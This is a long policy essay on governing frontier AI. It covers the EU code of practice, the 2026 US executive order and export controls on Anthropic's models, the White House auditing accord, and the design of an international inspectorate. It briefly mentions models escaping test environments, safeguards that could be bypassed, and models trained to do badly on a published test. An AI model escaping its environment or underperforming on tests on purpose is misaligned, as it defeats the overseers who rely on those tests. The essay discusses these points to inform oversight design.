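Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models in about ten months, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models took effect on schedule in August 2026. The drafters could move quickly partly because they left the hardest question, how much risk to accept, to each developer.

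Europe's experience supports both sides of the argument over whether standards should come before the power to enforce them. The prospect of a law produced standards that companies might never have written voluntarily, but the law was then delayed until the standards were ready. Such a delay would be riskier under a treaty between rivals. If obligations began only once a committee had agreed on a standard, a government that regretted signing could put them off indefinitely by having its experts raise objections.

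### The United States acted without a published standard

In 2026 the American government gained considerable control over the release of frontier models without a new law or a public standard. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed the threshold and so counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

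Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic had announced in April that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it wouldn't release the model publicly. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards to block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

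The shutdown lasted 19 days. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, a government request is voluntary in name only. Adam Conner, who wrote that piece, made the same argument in a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Center for American Progress is on the left, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

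Nobody outside the government can say for certain what standard Fable 5 failed to meet. The government didn't publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit the model's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence, without a report from an expert-led evaluation. The classified test in Trump's order can hardly have been the standard, because the agencies had until 1 August to develop it.

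If the concern was that the safeguards could be bypassed, a checkable standard would have specified how hard testers should try to bypass them, which tasks they should attempt, and how many successes would mean the model had failed. Anthropic could then have run the same test before release, or shown afterwards that it had fixed the problem, and OpenAI could have checked whether GPT-5.6 would pass. Without such a standard, both companies had to ask the government.

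The agencies reportedly finished their framework in early August, and the government declined to publish it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers have little chance of challenging a designation when the evidence is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access to models and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

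The government has some reason for secrecy, since a published hacking test might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. De Mooy replies that American export controls have managed this problem for decades. Officials published the encryption key length or chip performance that brought a product under the rules, and kept their assessment methods classified. She would do the same for AI and add a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

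The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the June order. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous ability, even though the order rules out a mandatory system. This is a fair point about domestic regulation, but a classified test is much less useful for an international agreement, because rival governments can't hold each other to a threshold that one of them keeps secret.

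The Fable 5 episode is good evidence for preparing standards early. Officials alarmed about a model acted within days, with no public test to apply. But a published standard might not have constrained them, because a government that values its freedom to act can ignore a voluntary one.

### Six companies hire auditors before they have standards

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and have an internal team check that monitoring. It is also to have an outside auditor assess whether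 the controls work, and an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

The accord had no deadlines at first. The White House task force that oversees it adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and met the companies on 3 December to set some dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

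An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. During that month, the auditor can list the company's controls, find out whether staff use them, read logs, repeat some of the company's tests, and compare the findings with what the company has promised in its published safety framework.

The auditor can't say whether the company's controls are good enough. International assurance standards allow accountants to give an opinion only against suitable criteria that the report's readers can also see. Without such criteria, accountants can carry out an agreed list of checks and report what they found, without giving a verdict.

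The difference matters for one of the accord's more specific promises, that models won't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. Suppose an auditor examines 200 test environments at one company and finds three, or 1.5%, from which a model could reach the internet. The company can close those gaps the next day, so the audit has done some good. But the control fails if the standard allows no gaps and passes if it allows 2%, and in early January there may be no standard.

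A company that writes its standard after seeing the auditor's findings could also choose a level it already meets. If all six companies write their own standards, they could all receive favourable reports in 2027 despite having quite different levels of safety.

Still, audits can show what a realistic standard would require, as ICAO's voluntary assessments did for its later audits. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If their auditors recorded findings in a common form, the companies could base a shared standard on evidence from all six, and a future inspectorate might be able to use it.

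The accord that top tech firms signed to police their own AI development is not legally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump calls it "morally binding", while critics object to its vague language and reliance on self-policing. AI labs will hire auditors to monitor model safety, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with already "accepting responsibility". If Sacks's view prevails, the accord may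 replace binding rules.

### Objections to starting with standards

Writing standards may take too long. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication, so one proposed in December 2026 would appear around the end of 2029. A committee has to agree on a draft, national members then have twelve weeks to vote on it, and another vote may follow revisions.

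AI may develop dangerous abilities before a standard can be finished. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how soon people could lose control of AI, but AI already has dangerous hacking abilities. Mythos was finding unknown software flaws in April 2026, and a committee that started work on a standard that month would finish around the spring of 2029.

If other dangerous abilities arrive before then, ISO is too slow, but a treaty may be too, because governments have to negotiate and ratify it. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal for AI safety institutes to write standards directly, which would be faster but somewhat less legitimate, and they accept that the work may have to happen outside the established organisations. China offers some evidence that standards can be developed quickly. Sheehan describes how, over four years, it built a system of mandatory registration,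 testing and technical standards that regulators keep revising, without dramatically slowing innovation. Those rules began with control of online information, though, and tests for extreme dangers may be harder to write.

Industry could also write the rules to suit itself. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Under the White House accord, for example, the companies that will meet to set standards are the ones whose models the auditors will examine. Starting with a law or treaty wouldn't remove the problem, since companies also lobby regulators and negotiators and employ many of the people who understand the models. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest considering a new standards body devoted to the safety of very powerful AI, with unusually open procedures and standards that are free to read in several languages. In treaty talks, each government's experts would also have a reason to look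 for loopholes that favoured the other country's companies, but less reason to object to loopholes that helped both countries' companies.

A bad early standard can be hard to get rid of. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the same threshold remains in the laws of California and New York and, according to De Mooy, in a 2026 federal bill. She notes that more efficient algorithms make such thresholds less effective.

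Drafters can reduce this risk by setting dates for revision. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review the compute threshold at least once a year and another to review it as often as every couple of months. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is too slow for a compute threshold. But some lock-in is desirable for a log format or a chip numbering system, because records are easier to compare if everyone keeps using the same format.

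Governments and companies can also use unfinished standards as an excuse for delay. Europe shows that this risk is real, even though its law came before the standards. The best protection is probably to start the obligation on a fixed date, with a cruder and stricter rule in force until the standard is ready. For instance, a treaty could prohibit the release of any model above a compute threshold until the parties agree on how to test it, which would give developers a reason to want the standard finished quickly.

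Cihon, who supports standards, raises the objection that matters most for frontier AI. In his reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, he explains that standards mainly spread good practice from a field's leaders to everyone else, and rarely change what the leaders do. But the most dangerous models will probably come from the leaders. For example, when Anthropic tested Mythos, it faced abilities that no committee had yet had time to study.

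Cihon thinks this limitation can be overcome and suggests a dedicated standards body that draws on organisations concerned about keeping AI under control. An inspectorate would also use standards differently from a company that wanted to learn good practice. A rule on keeping training logs would be useful to inspectors even if it taught a leading developer nothing, as long as the developer had to follow it. But only a law or a treaty could create that obligation, so standards alone are unlikely to restrain the leading developers.

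### When each order would be the right one

The right order depends mainly on how soon dangerous models will arrive and whether Washington and Beijing are willing to bind themselves.

If both governments were willing now, they should sign an agreement before writing standards. They could agree to halt large training runs, which would require few definitions, or they could begin a conditional treaty with security audits and reporting by cloud companies, measures that Scholefield and colleagues consider ready to introduce. The case for signing first is stronger the sooner dangerous models are likely to arrive, but urgency alone doesn't make governments willing to sign.

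Developing verification technology first would be right if both governments wanted a limit but neither trusted the other to keep it, as with the 150-kiloton treaty. They would still need some idea of what to limit, or engineers might spend years building equipment for the wrong rule.

Parallel national action is the best choice while neither government will accept binding commitments and the main dangers are accidents, criminals and terrorists. It becomes inadequate if each country starts dropping precautions for fear that the other already has.

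Standards should come before the power to enforce them if governments aren't ready for an agreement but might change their minds suddenly, and if there are at least a few years left to prepare. Even then, the argument that early standards make a later regime more likely or better is fairly convincing for log formats, chip identification and test procedures, which almost any agreement could use, but weak for the pass marks used to declare a model safe. There is also little sign in Europe or the United States that early standards make governments more willing to accept inspection.

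Governments can work on these tasks at the same time. Engineers can agree on log formats while hardware firms test sensors and diplomats negotiate, although all three groups need some of the same few experts. The order matters most when one step can't start until another is finished, as when Europe delayed its rules for high-risk AI because the supporting standards weren't ready.

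## What an international inspectorate needs in order to work

The fifth premise is that states can build an international body with the access, staff and authority to apply a safety standard. The standard defines what counts as compliance, but other arrangements are needed to get inspectors into data centres, pay their salaries and oblige someone to act on what they find. Existing inspectorates depend on such arrangements and have failed when one was missing.

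### Declarations and records

Inspectors usually start from a state's declaration, so a treaty has to oblige states to make one. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't. Its members have agreed since 1987 to exchange information every year about such things as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but the agreement isn't legally binding, and in most years fewer than half have sent anything.

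Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because they can compare it with what they find. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Samples that inspectors took at the plant indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. Without the declaration, the samples would have shown only that the plant contained plutonium, which was expected because it was built to handle it.

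An AI declaration should list sites and chips as well as large training runs. A developer that declares only its runs can leave one out. If it has also declared 25,000 chips, it has to explain what they were used for that quarter.

An international body also needs a national authority in each country to collect these records and make operators keep them. In March 2023, IAEA inspectors found that ten drums holding about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing from a site in Libya that the government didn't control. The armed forces in the area soon said they had found the drums nearby. The inspectors had planned to visit in 2022 but postponed the trip because of the security situation, and no Libyan authority had been able to monitor the site in the meantime.

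National nuclear authorities are often short of trained staff. The IAEA runs courses for them and in 2024 began a new round of help for Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. The United States and China wouldn't need that kind of help with AI, but a civilian regulator in either country couldn't vouch for what is inside a military data centre it had no right to enter.

### The right of access

Inspectors can lose access to places they used to visit, as they have in Iran. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026). Almost a year later, it still hadn't returned to any of the damaged sites. In a June 2026 statement to its board, the IAEA (2026) said that renewed fighting had stopped its field work in Iran in February, and that it had carried out only one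 inspection since, a recent one at the Bushehr power plant. By mid-September, inspectors had had almost no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with allies, accuses Iran of preventing inspections. Iran says routine inspections are "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

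Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. The unverified material includes about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, more than ten times the "significant quantity" the agency uses to plan its inspections.

A gap in inspections costs nuclear inspectors what they call "continuity of knowledge". They can't resume where they left off, because they no longer know whether the material in front of them is the material they measured before. A gap in AI inspections would do similar damage. In six months, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete two training runs of 10^26 operations, and the developer could move the resulting models elsewhere before inspectors returned.

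An inspectorate needs the right to make challenge inspections, because routine access covers only the places that a state has declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency has not made such a demand of any state since. *Safeguards in 2025*, the agency's plan for that year, includes staying ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested".

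A challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, which is probably why governments and inspectorates so rarely request one. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by giving each side a quota of short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first, that needed no justification. The quota covered only sites listed in the treaty. An AI treaty could extend it to any building that draws more than a certain amount of power, so that unannounced visits to unlisted sites would be routine.

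### Inspectors, laboratories and secrets

In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins on villages in Laos and Cambodia. An American university laboratory had found toxins in a few samples, but several government laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, and some scientists argued that the yellow spots suspected of being toxin were bee droppings. A United Nations team couldn't settle the question. The two sides had no laboratory they both trusted, no agreed method and no reliable record of who had handled the samples.

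The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, set up a network of laboratories in its member states. To stay in the network, a laboratory must regularly identify chemicals in test samples. The organisation sends material from an investigation to at least two of these laboratories. Laboratories that test AI models could be tested in a similar way. The inspectorate would train some models to have a hidden hacking ability and mix them with harmless ones. A laboratory that found the ability in all of 29 such models would have shown, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 90% of models with that ability. It would also have to clear most of the harmless models, because otherwise it could pass by reporting every model as dangerous.

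Finding staff may be harder than designing the tests. Many people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that would be inspected, at salaries an international body is unlikely to match. Governments could lend experts instead, but that would create a different problem.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Many of the inspectors were on loan from governments, and Iraq had complained of spying for years. Later that year the Security Council replaced the inspectorate with a new one whose staff worked for the United Nations.

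Secure rooms and cryptography can protect a model's weights, but Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can wipe a human inspector's memory. They suggest that inspectors who see secret material report each judgement only as compliant or not. Inspectors might also have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company. At the extreme, they might have to live and work in an isolated facility for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

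The milder arrangements for protecting secrets have some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But an inspectorate that protected secrets by giving only a one-word verdict would find it hard to persuade anyone who doubted its findings, because the accused state would have nothing to answer and other governments would have no evidence to weigh.

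### Disputed findings and the body that decides

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, neither side had inspectors who could check. The treaty's commission met twice to discuss the accusation but didn't resolve it. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile near Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display couldn't establish the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August.

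A procedure for disputes has to preserve evidence that both sides can examine again. Chemical weapons inspectors do this by splitting a sample and leaving part of it with the inspected state. For an AI test, each side could hold a sealed copy of the questions and answers, along with the model's cryptographic fingerprint. If they disagreed about the result, a second laboratory could rerun the test by a fixed date on a model with the same fingerprint. The developer would have to keep that version of the model until the deadline for disputes passed.

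Somebody must then decide whether the state has broken the agreement. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. In autumn 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people. Around the same time, Russia repeatedly vetoed extending the team's mandate, and the team disbanded. In June 2018 OPCW members voted by majority to give the organisation the power to name those responsible.

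The United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council, so the Council could not rule against either of them under an AI treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If one of the participating governments complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The U.S. government's November 2025 statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, treats the sanctions as back in force.

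Russia and China don't accept this. In June 2026 they joined Iran in calling an IAEA report on Iran legally invalid, according to *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (Ulyanov, 2026). Even a well-designed voting rule can't make powerful governments carry out a decision. In a treaty between the United States and China, the most credible penalty for cheating may be that the other side stops observing the limits too.

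### Money

The IAEA nearly ran out of money in 2026. In June, its director general warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of its budget, and both have increasingly paid late. According to *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members hadn't paid.

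The same two countries would probably provide the most funding for an AI inspectorate and undergo the most inspections. Either could weaken the inspectorate by paying late, without breaking any rule about access.

A fee on AI chips could fund the inspectorate. The IAEA's safeguards work cost its regular budget about €150 million a year in the early 2020s. Spread over the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, that comes to less than €8 per chip a year, while a chip can cost tens of thousands of euros. Manufacturers could pay several years' fees into a reserve when they sold each chip, so no parliament would have to vote on the money every year.

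### Changing the rules without a new treaty

An AI inspectorate will need to change its rules more often than a nuclear one, and the IAEA's experience suggests that even fairly minor changes can be difficult. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original text suspended too many of them and approved a stricter version. But each state had to agree to the change separately, and some never did.

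After almost two decades, the IAEA stopped drawing conclusions about those states, citing its limited ability to check them and the time that had passed. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary of the 2024 results shows 15 such states, up from none a year earlier. Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna was still urging the remaining holdouts to accept the new text or give up their protocols.

Shipping solved the same problem by changing how amendments to its safety rules take effect. Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of its parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances to take effect. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

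If an AI treaty included only two major powers, a similar rule would still in effect give each a veto. They could instead agree in advance how far the inspectorate may change a number on its own, and require both governments' consent for any larger change.

A treaty also needs a way to loosen its limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specified when the whole agreement should end because it had achieved its aim. Finke proposes fixing the limit on computation for a set period and founding a new organisation at the start, which would then specify the conditions for relaxing the limit. The most accurate condition, that the risk has fallen far enough, is also among the hardest to verify.

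Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the other members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Inspectors could also use the notice period to record what the departing state had, if it still let them in.

### How many inspectors AI would need

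The IAEA monitors many sites with a fairly small staff. In 2024 it had safeguards agreements with 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other visits at over 1,300 sites. That is an average of a little over two visits per site, and about ten for each of its roughly 300 inspectors. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras, seals and satellite images for much of its monitoring.

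An AI inspectorate might have fewer places to visit. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips were in data centres of 25,000 chips each, there would be about 800 sites, and many real sites are much larger. A few companies own most of the chips, and instruments can monitor the chips continuously.

Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often fail, and that replacing one inside a sealed enclosure could give a state the chance to tamper with it unless an inspector watched. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and chip problems caused more than half of them. At that rate, a site with 25,000 chips would have well over 2,000 chip problems a year. If each one needed a visit from an inspector, that site alone would need almost as many visits as the IAEA makes worldwide. The inspectorate would have to station inspectors at the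 largest sites, or let operators switch off faulty chips and replace them in batches.

Models also change much faster than a stock of plutonium. A developer may release several versions in a year, and each could need a new test. Looking for hidden sites would take still more people, mostly analysts.

The number of staff an inspectorate needs depends on the rule it enforces. An inspectorate that only checked a cap on computation could perhaps manage with about as many staff as the IAEA. One that tested every large model would need many more specialists, who are already in short supply.

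### Inspecting developers or inspecting regulators

In what Harack and colleagues call direct verification, international inspectors check the developers themselves. In indirect verification, a national regulator inspects the developers and the international body audits the regulator, as ICAO does in aviation. Governments that want to know what others are doing will tend to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, but governments under inspection will tend to prefer indirect verification because their own regulator can limit foreigners' access to their secrets.

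Direct verification costs more and reveals more, but it stops as soon as a government refuses inspectors access, as happened in Iran. Indirect verification can fail while appearing to work. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and regulators in other countries largely accepted the FAA's approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the FAA hadn't fully understood a flight control system that contributed to both crashes.

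The FAA wanted the aircraft to be safe, but in a race to build the most capable AI, a national regulator might want its country's developers to win and might not look very hard for violations. Indirect verification may still be good enough for smaller developers and for countries that have little to hide.

Argentina and Brazil have combined mutual and international inspection since the early 1990s. A joint agency sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, while the IAEA also inspects and draws its own conclusions. Each country gets information from people it trusts, and other countries don't have to rely on the two neighbours' word. The United States and China could copy this arrangement for their largest data centres and leave the smaller ones to national regulators.

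### Trusting private auditors

A regulator or an inspectorate could also hand some of its routine work to private auditors. Someone then has to check the auditors, and the certification industry has an established system for this. Each level answers to the one in the next row:

| Who checks | Whom they check | Against which standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A certification body, such as BSI | The AI developer | ISO/IEC 42001 |
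| A national accreditation body, such as Britain's UKAS | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Accreditation bodies from other countries | The national accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

UKAS explains that ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the competence, consistency and impartiality of auditors of any management system. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditors of AI management systems, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* states that American certifiers must now meet both standards.

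Some rules on independence specify what a certification body may do without it counting as consultancy. Under the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), used by India's accreditor, NABCB, it may lecture on public courses if it gives only generic information, and it may visit a client before the audit to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. The exemption doesn't cover training designed for a particular client, because an auditor who has taught a company how to pass may be reluctant to fail it.

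Canada's accreditor approved its first AI certification body while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, relying on a pilot (IAF, 2025). In November 2025 BSI, the British standards body, announced that it was the first certifier to win UKAS accreditation for AI management systems. It also warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, though it had an obvious interest in saying so (BSI, 2025).

Mutual recognition lets a certificate from one country count in another. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to accept the results. In January 2026, Global ACI took over these arrangements from the two international organisations that used to run them, according to the certification company TRECCERT. Global ACI hopes to launch a common mark on 1 May 2027, according to its *Newsletter*.

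This system has two large gaps when applied to a treaty. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors who examine how a company manages AI, which doesn't qualify them to test whether a model can break into a computer network. Mutual recognition also assumes that every accreditor wants its certificates to be credible, since exporters depend on them. A government hiding a training run could pressure its accreditor, its auditors and the developer at the same time.

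The White House accord requires an outside auditor but none of these safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would meet the requirement. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the developer, use defined criteria and submit to outside review.

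Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so stricter rules could bring it business. The criticism is still sound, as the history of financial auditing shows. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors.

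Those reforms still let companies choose and pay their auditors. An inspectorate could go further by assigning auditors to developers at random, paying the auditors from the chip fee and rotating them every few years.

### What states can do today

Few countries have much of this in place for AI. As of August 2026, slightly more than 40% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for independent verification and continuing compliance checks. More of them, about two-thirds, had such arrangements for writing and updating standards.

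Even the 40% figure comes from generous counting. To qualify, a country needs an official scheme for evaluating or certifying AI, which may be voluntary, and either continuing supervision or at least one result published since 2024. It could meet those conditions by certifying a company's paperwork, without ever testing a frontier model. France, Germany and Italy also each get credit for the same EU rules.

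Other parts of an inspection system are weaker. Only about a quarter of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, and fewer than 30% had them for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The countries also did relatively badly at registering AI systems and auditing their activity, which are the comparison's closest measures of the record-keeping a treaty would require. None of its 130 detailed indicators covers whether a country would let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

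## Which bodies could take on the inspection role

The European Union's AI Office can examine frontier models on the EU market, but no organisation has the right to inspect AI developers or data centres worldwide. For the fifth premise to hold, states would have to create one or give new powers to an existing one. In 2023 Trager and colleagues published the most developed proposal that starts from safety standards. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries and leave national regulators to inspect companies. Certified countries would refuse to trade AI products or inputs such as chips with uncertified countries.

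### What a country would have to do

In one version of the proposal, a country earns its certificate by requiring licences for:

- training a model with more than about 10^24 operations. The developer tells the regulator in advance about the data, the training method and the hardware, and the developer or an outside tester evaluates the risks. The regulator must be able to check that the run took place on the declared hardware.
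- companies that train models above some amount of computation. They must show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
- data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. They must account for every chip they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed ones.

The figures are only examples, but they leave a gap. On the European Commission's assumptions, 900 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than four weeks. A data centre that size would need no licence, and its operator would not have to report a customer who trained an unlicensed model there. Trager and colleagues suggest defining data centres by their total computing speed and taking nearby sites into account. That would close the gap only if the limit for data centres matched the limit for models.

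### Gaining, keeping and losing a certificate

Suppose a middle-sized country has one data centre with 2,000 chips and several companies that sell AI software abroad. It passes the three licensing laws and applies to the IAIO, whose auditors check that the laws match the standards and that the regulator can enforce them. They would probably also look at results, as FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, does when it judges countries on 11 outcomes.

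A country with too few experts can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. The IAIO then does the technical work, and the country imposes any penalties. This arrangement would make membership feasible for small states, and it is the only part of the scheme in which international inspectors would examine a developer.

A certificate lets the country's companies sell to other certified countries. It also makes the country eligible to buy advanced chips, although sellers could still refuse for other reasons.

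To keep the certificate, the country must adopt each revision of the standards and keep enforcing them. In a stronger version of the scheme, it must also write the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments often fail to punish a violator because each would rather leave it to others. With the restrictions written into law, the penalties would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to stop them. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow, reducing the agreement to its weaker form or ending it.

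The proposal includes no procedure for withdrawing a certificate, so the IAIO's founders would have to write one. Suppose auditors find that a country's regulator licensed a data centre without visiting it. If the country lost its certificate at once, every other member would have to stop buying its AI products, which seems too harsh for one regulator's failure. The IAIO would hesitate to impose this penalty, and countries would notice its reluctance. It could instead set a deadline for fixing the problem, then publish the finding, and then block new trade while existing contracts continued. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats countries that fail its assessments similarly.

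Some evidence suggests that trade penalties work. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found treaties were much more likely to achieve their aims when they included trade measures. They also cite FATF's figures, in which the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures mostly measure whether countries adopted the rules, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. They think trade restrictions would be compatible with world trade law, which has exceptions for safety and national security, as long as members didn't discriminate arbitrarily.

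The scheme also protects secrets fairly well, because foreign auditors see the regulator's work and not the models. Secrets are harder to protect from the people who write the standards. If an American developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the IAIO ought to lower its threshold, but explaining why would tell rivals that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend the change without giving its reasons, much as intelligence agencies share findings with the IAEA without naming their sources. They concede that this would be less persuasive. China might well suspect that the new threshold was aimed at Chinese companies.

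### Where the scheme could fail

Exclusion works best against countries that others can do without. FATF, for instance, first used its penalties on Nauru. If the IAIO withdrew the American certificate, the other members would have to give up American models and most of the world's advanced chips, so they would probably change the rule instead.

China already bears part of the penalty because its access to advanced chips is restricted. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China could open its regulators to foreign auditors and still be denied chips, because a certificate wouldn't guarantee access.

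Import bans are also harder to apply to software than to aircraft. Anyone can download a model whose weights are public, and a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used it to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to develop further to cope with this.

One suggestion is that a small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. Allies would agree faster and share more information. But a group led by the United States without China, or by China without the United States, would certify only countries its members already trusted, so they would learn nothing about the rival they feared.

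Governments would also have strong reasons to influence the findings, because a certificate could be worth billions in trade. Trager and colleagues reject the IAEA's practice of referring violations to the UN Security Council, which they consider too politicised and too slow for AI. But the IAIO's board would face the same pressure. Trager and colleagues propose reserving seats on it for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology, so the United States and China would help judge their own compliance. Both countries might refuse to join on any other terms, and Trager and colleagues note that the major powers' interests differ more over AI than over nuclear weapons or aviation.

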